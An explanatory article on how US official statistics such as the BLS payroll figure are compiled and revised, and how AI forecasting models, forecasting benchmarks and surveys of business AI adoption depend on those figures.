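# How AI forecasting and the measurement of AI depend on official statistics

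## What is an official statistic, and how is one made?

Official statistics are figures that government bodies produce, under published methods and release rules, on subjects such as jobs, prices, output and energy. Central banks use them to set interest rates, and firms use them to plan. AI developers train forecasting systems on long runs of official figures, score the predictions against the next official release, and build chatbots that look the figures up. Economists who want to know how quickly firms are adopting AI, or whether people are losing jobs because of it, mostly start from government surveys. The quality of a country's statistics therefore limits how well AI can forecast its economy and how well economists can measure AI's effects on it.

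A statistical agency is a government body whose main job is to produce official statistics. Its work is easiest to follow through a single number, and the monthly change in US payroll jobs is a good example. The figure moves markets, and the agency that produces it, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in the US Department of Labor, documents nearly every step. On 4 December 2026, in *The Employment Situation* (2026), BLS put the change for November at minus 6,000 jobs.

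The number comes from the Current Employment Statistics (CES) survey of employers. It counts jobs, so a person with two jobs counts twice, and it leaves out farm workers, the self-employed and people who work in private households. The unemployment rate in the same release comes from a different survey, the Current Population Survey (CPS), for which Census Bureau interviewers contact about 60,000 households a month.

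### From a list of employers to a first estimate

The survey starts with a list of worksites. US employers pay a tax that funds unemployment insurance, and every quarter they report their employment and wages to their state. These filings are administrative data, which are records that a government collects to run a programme and then reuses for statistics. BLS links them to make the list, a register of millions of worksites that covers about 97 percent of the jobs the survey is meant to measure.

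BLS draws a sample from this register, as it explains in the design chapter of its handbook, *Current Employment Statistics*. Within each state, it sorts private employers into 104 groups, based on 13 industries and 8 size classes, and picks at random from each group. It always includes employers with 1,000 or more workers, because they make up less than 1 percent of the tax accounts but hold nearly a third of private jobs, and leaving one out by chance would make the estimate less accurate. Each smaller firm in the sample carries a weight to represent the ones left out. If BLS picks one firm in every hundred, each chosen firm's answer counts a hundred times. BLS doesn't need to sample government employment this way, since many public bodies report their full payroll counts.

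*Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*, by BLS staff members Manning and Mance, reports that the survey covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with some 622,000 worksites. BLS asks each for its headcount in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, then has 9 to 16 days to collect answers before it must start calculating. Some employers cannot meet that deadline because their pay period has not ended.

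The response rate, the share of eligible sampled households or firms that answer a survey, is around 40 percent for this survey, according to the economist David Johnson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank (Johnson (2026), in *Threats to Headline Economic Statistics*).

What BLS does with the answers it has is simple at heart. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sets the method out in the calculation chapter of the handbook. For each detailed industry it takes only the worksites that reported both this month and last month, the "matched sample", and computes:

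jobs this month = jobs last month × (weighted headcount this month ÷ weighted headcount last month) + an allowance for firms that opened or closed

Suppose an industry had 1,000,000 jobs in October, and its matched worksites had, after weighting, 400,000 workers in October and 402,000 in November. The ratio is 1.005, so the estimate rises to 1,005,000. If the allowance for new and closed firms is 500, the November figure is 1,005,500. BLS does this for each industry and adds up the results.

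The formula builds each month's level on the month before, so an error in the ratio stays in the level until something outside the survey corrects it. A worksite that fails to report drops out of the matched sample, which amounts to assuming that its headcount changed at the same rate as at similar worksites that did report. If the worksites that don't report are shrinking faster, the estimate comes out too high. This is nonresponse bias, the error that arises when those who do not answer a survey differ from those who do.

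In some cases BLS fills the gap explicitly by imputation, which means filling in a missing answer by a stated rule, from similar cases or from an earlier period. It does this for certain always-sampled employers whose hiring follows its own seasonal pattern. If one of them doesn't report for a month, BLS uses that employer's own past change for the same time of year.

BLS has to make an allowance for firms opening and closing because its survey can't pick up either promptly. A new firm reaches the register only when its tax filings do, 7 to 9 months after the month they cover, and BLS then has to sample it and persuade it to take part. In practice, a firm is at least a year old before it can appear in the survey. Firms that have just closed are also hard to identify because they tend not to respond. BLS first leaves closed firms out of the calculation. This in effect still counts their jobs,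 which makes up for the uncounted jobs at new firms because the two numbers are roughly equal in most months. BLS then estimates the remaining difference with an ARIMA model, a standard technique for projecting a series from its own past, fitted to several years of tax records.

So part of the official jobs figure is a forecast. In one small industry, tax preparation services, BLS gives the survey answers no weight and uses only forecasts. BLS says the total would be considerably less accurate without the model, which is plausible. But a model that learns from the last few years will tend to miss a sudden change in how many firms open and close, which is when people most want an accurate figure.

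The last step is seasonal adjustment, which removes the ups and downs that recur every year, such as shops hiring before Christmas. BLS recalculates the seasonal factors each month with the newest data. It also has special rules for unusual cases, including one that removes the poll workers local governments hire for a day in November of even-numbered years.

The published number then carries a margin of error, because another random sample would have given a slightly different answer. In the handbook's example, an industry with 8.5 million jobs has a standard error of 0.4 percent, or 34,000 jobs. The usual 90 percent range is 1.645 times that, or about 56,000 jobs either way. This margin of error explains why BLS described November's estimated loss of 6,000 jobs as "essentially unchanged". The range covers only random differences between samples, not nonresponse bias or a mistaken allowance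 for new firms.

### Revisions and the count from tax records

A revision corrects a published figure as more reports arrive. BLS keeps collecting answers for the month for six weeks after the first deadline. It publishes a second estimate one month after the first and a third a month after that. New seasonal factors also shift the numbers a little.

The September 2026 jobs figure shows how much an official statistic can be revised. PBS News' *Disappointing 29,000 jobs added in September as unemployment ticks up* (2026) reported the first estimate on 2 October. BLS doubled that estimate a month later, then cut it to nearly zero in December.

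| Release | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | +29,000 | | |
| November 2026 | +60,000 | +165,000 | |
| December 2026 | +3,000 | +144,000 | −6,000 |

Each row of this table is part of a vintage, which is a data series as it stood on a given date, before later revisions. Anyone who looked up September's job growth in mid-October, mid-November and mid-December found three different official figures, each correct as of its date.

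BLS could avoid much of this by waiting, but federal rules require it to keep the gap between the reference period and the release as short as practicable, and an early rough figure is very useful. Manning and Mance call the later refinement a strength rather than a deficiency. That seems right for readers who know that the first figure is provisional, but a headline may leave that out, and a computer program may not take it into account.

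After the third estimate, the figure doesn't change until the annual benchmark revision, which corrects the survey estimate to match a near-complete count. The count comes mostly from the same unemployment insurance filings that supplied the list of employers. Once the March filings are in, BLS replaces its survey-based employment level for that month with the count. For the 3 percent of jobs the filings miss, it uses railroad pension records and other sources, some of them about two years old.

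That fixes March but leaves a jump between February and March, so BLS spreads the correction backwards in a straight line. February gets eleven-twelfths of it, January ten-twelfths, and so on down to one-twelfth for the previous April. This assumes the error built up at a steady rate. If most of it arose in two months, the corrected history will still spread it evenly over twelve, and people using that history won't be able to tell when most of the error arose.

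The corrections can be larger than the monthly job gains that BLS reports. The economist Dean Baker, in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (2026), lists the recent ones as 598,000 fewer jobs for the year to March 2024 and 898,000 fewer for the year to March 2025. Spread over twelve months, the second comes to about 75,000 jobs a month, more than the average monthly gain of 67,000 that BLS reported for the year to October 2026. The preliminary figure for March 2026, which BLS released on 28 August, was much smaller, at 79,000 fewer jobs. Even its direction was hard to predict, and a day or two earlier the economist Guy Berger had written in *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate* (2026) that an upward revision was more likely than a downward one.

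The November 2026 figure can therefore change for years after it is first published. BLS plans to publish the second estimate on 8 January 2027. The third is due in early February, when BLS will also apply the March 2026 benchmark. In February 2028, BLS will adjust the November figure by eight-twelfths of whatever correction the March 2027 count requires. Small changes can follow for several more years, because BLS recalculates five years of seasonally adjusted data with every benchmark.

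### Who makes the figures

Most countries have one national statistical office. Britain has the Office for National Statistics, Argentina has INDEC, Greece has ELSTAT and China has its National Bureau of Statistics. The United States has 13 principal statistical agencies. Eleven are in nine cabinet departments, and the other two are in the National Science Foundation and the Social Security Administration. BLS covers work and prices, and the Energy Information Administration covers fuel and electricity. In the Department of Commerce, the Census Bureau surveys households and businesses, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles gross domestic product. A chief statistician in the White House's Office of Management and Budget coordinates the agencies. The office also keeps a list of 36 "principal federal economic indicators", including the jobs report, that agencies must release on dates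 fixed in advance.

In Johnson's view, this arrangement helps each agency know what its department needs, but it also means that the agencies write separate standards, struggle to share data and find it harder to defend themselves than one big office would. The agencies also depend on each other more than the organisation chart shows. The jobs figure, for example, uses tax filings that state governments collect and several sources from the Census Bureau, so a problem at one agency can affect another's numbers.

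Nearly all of these bodies formally answer to politicians who have a stake in the results. A government facing an election would like low inflation and strong hiring, and it pays the people who measure both. Outsiders cannot repeat a survey of 622,000 worksites to check the figure, so they have to trust the agency that produced it. The employers and households that supply the data need some trust in the agency too, or they stop answering. This is the reasoning behind the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, ten standards that European statisticians drew up in the early 1990s, when formerly communist countries were rebuilding their statistical offices. The United Nations General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. Under the principles, statisticians choose methods on professional grounds, release results impartially to everyone, keep individual answers confidential and use them only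 for statistics, and may speak up when someone misuses a figure. Ministers still decide how much money an agency gets and, within limits, what it measures. They are not supposed to interfere with the results, and in the United States, laws and White House directives are meant to prevent them from doing so.

### How the figures reach software

BLS publishes its numbers on its own website, but many researchers and programmers get them from FRED, a free database. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, one of the US central bank's twelve regional banks, runs FRED. Its staff gather hundreds of thousands of series from statistical agencies and other sources and put them in the same format. Each series has a short code, such as PAYEMS for total payroll jobs. A program sends the code to FRED and gets back a list of dates and values. The PAYEMS values are levels, in thousands of jobs, so the program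 has to subtract the previous month's level from the current month's to get the headline change.

An ordinary request to FRED returns the latest revision for every month. A request today for September 2026 returns payroll growth of 3,000, without showing that the figure was ever 29,000 or 60,000. A companion archive, ALFRED, keeps each value with the dates between which it was current. A program can retrieve the payroll series from ALFRED as it stood on 15 October 2026, which is what a forecaster could have seen that day. But a programmer who does not know about revisions has no reason to request the earlier version.

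The St. Louis Fed republishes agencies' statistics in its FRED database and does not survey anyone itself, so errors and gaps in the agencies' data reach every program that draws on FRED. For example, neither BLS nor FRED has an unemployment rate for October 2025, because a government shutdown stopped the household survey that month.

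## How do AI forecasting systems use official statistics?

AI forecasting systems use official statistics in three ways. Some programs take the past values of a series as input and project the next ones. Other models are trained on official figures to estimate something from indirect evidence, such as a village's wealth from a satellite image. People also check forecasts against the published figures. An error in an official figure makes a forecast worse in the first case, gives a model a wrong example to learn from in the second, and can lower a good forecaster's score in the third.

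### Past figures as input

ARIMA, the technique BLS uses to account for new and closed firms, fits a few coefficients to one series at a time. Developers instead train a time-series foundation model on a very large number of series, and it can then forecast new ones with little or no further training. Google Research released a leading example, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) describes how TimesFM-3 turns past values into a forecast.

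If a user supplies 240 months of payroll employment, the program first rescales the values, so that series in thousands of jobs and in percent end up in a similar range, and removes any strong straight-line trend. It then cuts the series into blocks of 32 consecutive values, which gives seven and a half blocks. The program turns each block into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through 20 layers of a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, which processes each block using information from the blocks before it. For each future month, the model returns nine values, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of its predicted distribution, and the middle one serves as the forecast.

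Ebrahim and colleagues gave the model only the raw numbers from the official series, without telling it that they were monthly. This series was its only source of information about the US labour market. The model had learned general patterns in training, such as how trends change and seasons repeat. The documented training data contain more than a trillion data points from a public collection of time series, counts of visits to Wikipedia pages, Google search trends and artificial series. Economic and financial series make up only a small part of the training data for general-purpose models of this kind, so these models depend on official statistics mainly when forecasting.

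Forecasting systems are more accurate when they have long histories to work from. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 1,000 monthly series from M4, a forecasting competition, first from their full histories and then from only the last 24 months. With the short history, the error of TimesFM-3 rose by about 13 percent. The error of AutoARIMA, a program that tries many ARIMA formulas and keeps the one that fits best, rose by about 25 percent, because two years are too few to estimate a seasonal pattern. When an agency stops a survey and later starts a different one, forecasters therefore lose a long continuous history as well as the missing months.

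**Testing without hindsight.** The usual test of a forecasting model is a backtest, which gives the model data up to a past date and compares its forecasts with what followed. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) describe two ways later information can leak into this test. The model may have trained on data from the months it is supposed to predict, or on revised figures that no forecaster had at the time. The second leak matters because revisions are large. For US economic growth, the average revision to the first estimate is more than one percentage point at an annual rate.

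Their own model, MACROCAST, avoids both leaks. It has about one million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), against 330 million for TimesFM-3, so they can retrain it for every monthly vintage. They first train it on about ten million artificial series containing trends, waves, jumps and spikes, which takes roughly 28 hours on one graphics processor and uses no real data. Then, for each month since August 1999, they take the data exactly as the ALFRED archive recorded them, fit several standard economic models to that vintage, and use those models to simulate artificial histories of the US economy. They add reshuffled stretches of the actual vintage, each two to eight years long, and train the model on this material, which takes nine minutes per vintage.

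The model learns its percentiles through a lopsided penalty. If *q* is the predicted value for percentile τ and *y* is what happened, the penalty is

τ × (y − q) when y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) when y is below q

If a model puts the 90th percentile at 100,000 new jobs, an outcome of 110,000 gives a penalty of 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000, while an outcome of 90,000 gives a penalty of only 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000. Training to minimize this penalty pushes the prediction up until only about one outcome in ten exceeds it.

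Carriero and colleagues tested MACROCAST on 123 series from FRED-MD, a collection of monthly US data that the St. Louis Fed maintains for researchers. The forecasts ran from August 1999 to December 2024, excluding the first half of 2020 because of the pandemic, and extended up to twelve months ahead. Some were nowcasts, which are estimates of the present or recent past made before the official figure is out. The researchers compared MACROCAST with a simple rule that predicts each value from the one before it. MACROCAST beat the rule in about 80 percent of the combinations of series and forecast horizon, but usually not by much. Its median error was 3 percent smaller one month ahead and half a percent smaller a year ahead.

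Payroll jobs were the exception, with MACROCAST's error 25 percent smaller than the simple rule's one month ahead and 10 percent smaller a year ahead. For the unemployment rate, MACROCAST cut the one-month error by only 4 percent, while Amazon's much larger Chronos-2 cut it by 19 percent. Chronos-2 may have trained on data from some of the months it was forecasting, but that isn't needed to explain its result, because a conventional statistical model fitted only to the data available at each date also cut the error by 19 percent.

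A test like this must also specify which version of a figure counts as the truth. Carriero and colleagues used the vintage published about six months after the target month, which avoids the noisy first release and keeps revisions made much later out of the score. For payroll jobs, six months is often too early. A forecast of job growth in January 2024 is scored against data from around July 2024, but BLS did not apply its large downward benchmark revision for the year to March 2024 until February 2025. According to BLS's later figures, the "actual" growth used in that part of the test was about 50,000 jobs a month too high.

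**A test on months after training.** Ebrahim and colleagues dealt with the first leak by choosing months that TimesFM-3 could not have trained on, since its documented real-world data stop in November 2023. They gave TimesFM-3 and several classical methods 101 FRED-MD series covering the 240 months to December 2024, and had each method forecast the next 18 months, to June 2026. Their score is a method's average error divided by the average error that a naive rule, which repeats an earlier value, makes on the series' own history. Lower scores are better.

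| Forecast period | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 to June 2026 | 0.540 | 0.607 |
| November 2025 to June 2026 only | 0.722 | 0.857 |

Over the full 18 months the difference is not statistically significant, and the median scores are close, at 0.411 for AutoARIMA and 0.426 for TimesFM-3. A few large misses account for much of the gap in the averages. For example, short-term interest rates fell in 2024, and TimesFM-3 predicted a much larger further fall than occurred. In the last eight months, TimesFM-3's error was about a fifth larger than AutoARIMA's and only the naive rules did worse, but eight months from a single starting date is weak evidence. On this evidence, a large pre-trained model has no clear advantage over a much older method on US economic series.

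This test prevented only one of the two kinds of data leakage. The histories came from the August 2026 vintage, so the 2024 figures included benchmark revisions that had not been published at the end of 2024. Every method had the same advantage, which probably leaves the ranking about right but makes all the errors look smaller than they would have been in real use. The series also had to be complete, which rules out any with a gap, such as the unemployment rate and the consumer price index, which have no values for October 2025.

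These forecasting systems depend only partly on statistical agencies, because FRED-MD combines agency figures on jobs, prices, output and housing with interest rates, exchange rates and stock prices from financial markets. MACROCAST gained most on the payroll series, which would not exist without BLS. TimesFM-3's worst misses were on interest rates, which BLS does not produce.

### Surveys as training labels

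Many poor countries have no monthly jobs figure to feed into a model, and years can pass between household surveys. Researchers try to fill the gaps with satellite images, but a model has to learn how images relate to wealth from places where someone has measured wealth on the ground.

Much of that measurement comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys, which the US government began funding in the 1980s. National statistical offices and health ministries carry out the surveys with technical help from an American contractor. Interviewers ask households whether they have electricity, what their floor is made of, and whether they own things like a refrigerator or a motorbike. Researchers combine the answers into a wealth index for each village or neighbourhood. The survey also publishes the location of each village or neighbourhood, shifted by up to a few kilometres to protect people's privacy.

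During training, the network estimates a village's wealth from a satellite image. The training program compares the estimate with the survey's wealth index and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the difference. After thousands of villages, the network has learned which visible features, such as roads, roofs and night-time lights, are associated with higher survey wealth.

In a 2020 paper in *Nature Communications*, Yeh, Perez and colleagues used household surveys to train a model that estimates wealth from satellite images, covering about 20,000 villages in 23 African countries. In countries the model had not trained on, it explained 70 percent of the variation in village wealth. That is accurate enough to tell richer areas from poorer ones, which helps in deciding where to send aid. The model was less accurate on change over time, explaining at most half of the variation in how district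 wealth had changed. This matters most to governments that want to know whether poverty is falling, because maps that depend on old surveys are weakest at measuring change.

In early 2025 the US government ended its funding for the programme as part of its cuts to foreign aid, which interrupted surveys already under way. The Gates Foundation later provided interim money to continue some of the work. Developers can still train models on the old surveys, but the relationship between satellite images and living standards changes over time. If metal roofs get cheaper and spread to poor villages, a model trained on surveys from ten years ago will overestimate how well off those villages are. Without a new survey, developers would have no way to detect the mistake or tell how far off the model's maps are.

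### Published figures as the answer key

Language models can also make forecasts, but they're much harder to test on past events than the numerical models above. Their training text includes official figures from news reports, research papers and the agencies' own releases. A model trained in 2026 and asked to forecast, as of December 2018, the unemployment rate for 2019 may reproduce the published rate from its training text, and telling it to pretend that it is still 2018 does not remove that information.

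Language models also mix up successive estimates of the same statistic, because text about the economy rarely states whether a number is the first estimate or a later revision. News stories from the autumn of 2026 gave three different figures for September's job growth, and a model trained on all of them could return any of the three or something in between. Such a model is a poor stand-in for a forecaster of the time, who knew only the first figure, and an unreliable source for the final one.

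This casts doubt on some impressive results. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici reported in 2024 that inflation forecasts from a language model had smaller errors at most horizons than the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running poll of economists. Carriero and colleagues list that work among the studies that do not rule out both kinds of leak. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, also gives leaked information as its main reason for distrusting papers that use backtests to claim that language models forecast better than the best humans.

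Numerical models can also be tested on data they were trained on. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 count in which only about 6 percent of the 401 datasets used to test 22 time-series foundation models were absent from every model's training data.

ForecastBench, which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute runs, avoids this problem by asking only about things that haven't happened yet. It collects questions from nine sources every night and releases a set every two weeks (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). About half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people have already put a probability on the event. Software writes the other half from datasets, using fixed templates such as whether a value will be higher on a later date than on the day the forecast is due. For each dataset question, forecasters give probabilities for up to eight dates, from a week to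 ten years ahead.

The score is the Brier score, (f − o)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

When Karger and colleagues published their paper, the bank held 4,375 dataset questions.

| Source | Questions | What it covers |
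|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 3,220 | Armed conflicts and protests |
| Yahoo! Finance | 509 | Financial markets |
| Wikipedia | 428 | Facts that change, such as chess ratings |
| FRED | 166 | Economic series |
| DBnomics | 52 | Public data from many institutions |

FRED supplied under 4 percent of the question bank, but its share of each round is much larger because ForecastBench draws an equal number of questions from each source. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis from August, a round now has 500 questions, half from markets and half from the same five datasets. With equal sampling, about 50 questions, or 10 percent of the round, would come from FRED.

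DBnomics supplies a similar share of the questions. It republishes figures from national statistical offices, but all 52 of its questions fell under environment and energy, and the paper's example is about the temperature at a weather station in Abbeville, in northern France. Some FRED series are market prices rather than official statistics, but some questions taken from prediction markets concern official releases. Overall, probably about a tenth of ForecastBench's questions depend on statistical agencies. Metaculus, a forecasting site, also uses FRED in MiniBench, a series of two-week contests for AI systems in which software writes and settles questions from public sources.

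For a question from FRED, ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent value of the official series and later scores them on a new value of the same series. A steady bias in the agency's figures would therefore hardly show up in the scores, since it would be in both values.

**How the models compare with people.** In July 2024 ForecastBench put questions to 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting competitions, and to 500 members of the public. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096 and the public's 0.121, where lower is better. The best language model scored 0.122, even though it had been given the market prices. On dataset questions alone, the superforecasters scored 0.118 and the same model scored 0.138.

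The gap has since closed. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put superforecasters ahead of the best model, with scores of 0.081 and 0.101 (lower is better), and projected parity for late 2026. Parity came sooner, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which found that by July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. AI had drawn level on dataset questions in May, and in July, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on an early scoreboard that counts only those questions. The institute says dataset questions suit language models because they reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often something happens. If that's right, the systems' success depends partly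 on long, clean, freely available data series.

The comparison is weakest on the human side. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models keep improving while the superforecasters' score comes from one exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that its extrapolation gets less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The market half of the test also has a problem, because forecasters receive the market's price with the question, and Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price, while none reliably beat it.

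In a separate contest with up-to-date human forecasts, ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 1 December 2026). The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Together the two contests make a good case that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as very good humans.

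ForecastBench settles a dataset question with the latest available value and settles it again when that value changes, so a revision to an official statistic can change a forecast's score. Suppose a question asks whether US payroll employment will rise from October to November 2026, and a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance that it will. If BLS first estimates a loss of 6,000 jobs, the answer is no and the forecast scores 0.49. If BLS later revises the loss to a small gain, the answer becomes yes and the same forecast scores 0.09.

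Prediction markets cannot work like that, because they pay out money and need a final answer. They name a resolution source, the publication that decides the outcome, and fix a moment when it counts. On Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on events, a payroll contract pays a fixed sum if the number in the BLS release is above a stated level. Kalshi's standard terms disregard revisions published after the contract has expired. The same forecast can therefore be right under one rule and wrong under another. Take a forecast that the economy would add more than 25,000 jobs in September 2026:

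| Rule | Figure that counts | Was the forecast right? |
|---|---|---|
| Market contract | First release | Yes (29,000) |
| ForecastBench | Latest value | No, as of December (3,000) |
| MACROCAST's test | Value about six months later | Unknown until about March 2027 |

Using the first release lets traders know when a contract is over, while waiting for revisions gives researchers a more stable number. But the first-release rule rewards people for predicting what BLS will announce, including its errors. In the year to March 2025, the monthly figures ran far too high. Someone who bet on the true count would have lost money on many of those contracts, months before tax records confirmed that count.

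## Which measurements of AI's progress and effects rest on official statistics?

Researchers and AI companies could still measure AI's capabilities, computing power and use if every statistical agency closed. Researchers measure capabilities by giving a model a test and counting the correct answers. They estimate AI companies' computing power from chip sales and satellite pictures of data centres. The research group Epoch AI keeps public trackers of model capabilities, data centres and chip sales, and publishes *Polling on AI usage*. AI companies know from their logs how many people use their products and for what.

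Statistical agencies matter for measuring AI's effects on the economy. Estimating the share of firms that use AI requires reaching firms that don't, and those firms don't appear in AI companies' logs. Determining whether AI is causing job losses also requires data on workers whom AI hardly affects, for comparison.

| Question | Main US source | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| How capable are the models? | Tests | Researchers, AI companies |
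| How much computing power is there? | Company reports, satellite images | Research groups |
| What do people use a chatbot for? | Usage logs | AI companies |
| How many businesses use AI? | Business surveys | Census Bureau |
| Are exposed workers losing jobs? | Household and employer surveys, a list of job tasks | BLS, Census Bureau, Department of Labor |
| Is AI raising productivity? | National and industry accounts | Bureau of Economic Analysis, BLS |
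| How much do firms invest, and how many chips do they import? | National accounts, customs records | Bureau of Economic Analysis, Census Bureau |
| How much electricity does AI use? | Utilities' sales | Energy Information Administration |

The two groups overlap somewhat. GDPval, a test OpenAI published in 2025, measures how well models do realistic work tasks. OpenAI chose the occupations using official figures on wages and each industry's share of GDP. Anthropic uses the Department of Labor's list of job tasks to sort people's conversations with its model Claude. A mistake in the official data would make these choices less representative, but wouldn't change how well a model did on a given task.

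### How many businesses use AI?

The most up-to-date official source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). Each year the bureau picks about 1.2 million businesses from its register and divides them into six panels of about 200,000. Every two weeks it sends the next panel a link to a 24-question form, so each panel gets the survey every 12 weeks. Taking part is voluntary, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), and the bureau discards late answers.

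Only about 10 to 15 percent of the businesses surveyed respond, according to Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, written for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. The main BLS employer surveys have higher response rates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026). From November 2025 to February 2026, the Census Bureau added a longer set of AI questions. About 117,000 businesses responded, or around 10 percent, according to slides by Census staff that the National Academies published.

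To correct for missing answers, the bureau weights the replies to match the whole panel by state, industry and size. But nonresponse bias remains if using AI itself makes a firm more likely to answer. Suppose 20 out of every 100 similar shops use AI, and 18 percent of the users answer the survey but only 9 percent of the others do. On average, 3.6 users and 7.2 non-users will reply, so the survey will estimate AI use at 33 percent instead of 20. The overall response rate would be about 11 percent, which is normal for this survey. The bureau has no complete record of which firms use AI, so it can't check whether this is happening.

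The national figure changes fairly smoothly, but figures for single industries fluctuate. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's copy of the Census data, shows health care firms' AI use at 21.6, 18.6 and 21.8 percent in three successive surveys in early 2026. So many firms are unlikely to have stopped using AI and started again within a month. The Economic Innovation Group puts the standard errors for industry figures at about 1 to 3 percentage points. About 28 percent of state figures are missing, Goldschlag reports, because the bureau withholds numbers that could reveal a firm's answers.

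The survey also provides little information about how much firms use AI. Its main question allows only a yes or no answer, as Beech (2026) notes in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*. A florist who asked a chatbot to write one advertisement counts the same as a bank that uses AI in every department. Adoption rates also depend on whether researchers weight firms by their number of employees. In 2018, according to Brookings' *Counting AI*, fewer than 6 percent of US firms regularly used AI, but the weighted figure was 18 percent because large firms were more likely to use it.

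The survey is good at showing changes quickly. It also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. The Economic Innovation Group found that expected use began to rise faster in August 2024, and that actual use followed at the start of 2025.

### The change of wording in November 2025

Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks in "producing goods or services". On 17 November 2025 it began asking about AI in "any of its business functions". A furniture factory whose accountant used a chatbot to draft invoices might have answered no to the first question and yes to the second. When the question changed, measured use rose from 10 to 17 percent.

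A gap in the data just before the wording changed made the break worse. The government shutdown that left October 2025 without an unemployment rate also stopped the BTOS from 1 October to 13 November, so the bureau missed three rounds of answers. The last figure under the old wording and the first under the new one are eight weeks apart, and the published series has no period when both questions were asked.

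Someone who downloaded the figures and didn't know about the change would conclude that AI use had taken off that autumn. A rise of 7 points in eight weeks is a pace of about 45 points a year, and a straight line at that pace has every business in the country using AI by September 2027. The figures under each wording tell a calmer story:

| What the trend uses | Rise in share of firms using AI, points per year |
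|---|---|
| Old question only, from August 2024 | 4.4 |
| Last old answer to first new answer | about 45 |
| New question only, November 2025 to October 2026 | about 8 |

In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted a trend to the old question alone and found that it had steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year. At the steeper rate, eight weeks would add about 0.7 points, so roughly 6 of the 7 points came from the change in wording.

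The change in wording also distorts comparisons across whole years. Measured use more than doubled, from about 10 percent in September 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, but a good part of that increase comes from the new wording, and there is no agreed way to remove that effect. If the new question adds a fixed 6 or 7 points, the old question would have given about 18 percent in October 2026. If it raises every figure by the same proportion, the old question would have given about 15 percent. Adoption has risen by about 8 points a year since the change under the first assumption and by about 5 under the second. It has probably sped up, but these data don't show by how much.

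The effect of the change also seems to differ with firm size. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison charted the figures for firms with 250 or more employees. Their AI use was around 12 percent in September 2025, around 30 percent by February 2026 and around 40 percent in October. Large firms have more office departments that the old wording could leave out, so a single national correction would probably be too small for them.

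One Census Bureau economist opposed changing the survey question about business AI use because it meant starting the series again, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Ramp, a payments company that publishes its own count of firms paying for AI, supports the new question because it covers back offices, where so much American work happens. Both are right, since the new question measures something more useful but replaced one with two years of data.

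The bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order required the government to use a new name for AI. The question now uses the term "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The share of firms answering yes was 24.6 percent in the last survey before the change, 24.2 percent in the first one after it, and 25.0 percent in the latest, which covers the two weeks to 1 November. The new name does not seem to have stopped many firms from answering yes, though a small effect would be hard to see in two surveys.

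### The slower survey, and why the counts differ

The Annual Business Survey, which the Census Bureau runs with the National Science Foundation, goes to between 300,000 and 850,000 businesses depending on the year. Its longer form has room for detailed questions, and researchers have used it to show that AI users tend to be large or young firms with higher productivity and pay. But the bureau doesn't ask about AI every year, and the results are about two years old when they come out. The 2023 survey asked about 2020 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release, and the bureau published the results in autumn 2024.

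The questions also vary from one edition to the next. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, tried to build one series of AI use from several editions, and added the BTOS for 2023:

| Year | Survey | Used AI | Did not use AI | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Annual Business Survey | 3.4% | 89.9% | 6.7% |
| 2021 | Annual Business Survey | 4.8% | 95.2% | not an option |
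| 2022 | Annual Business Survey | 5.2% | 70.2% | 24.6% |
| 2023 | BTOS | 4.4% | 81.2% | 14.4% |

These figures show business use of AI falling in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, probably because the 2022 figure covers any use or testing over three years, while the 2023 figure covers two weeks. A quarter of firms in the 2022 data didn't know whether they used AI, so the true share could have been anywhere from 5 to 30 percent. Some of these firms probably had AI inside software they had bought for another purpose.

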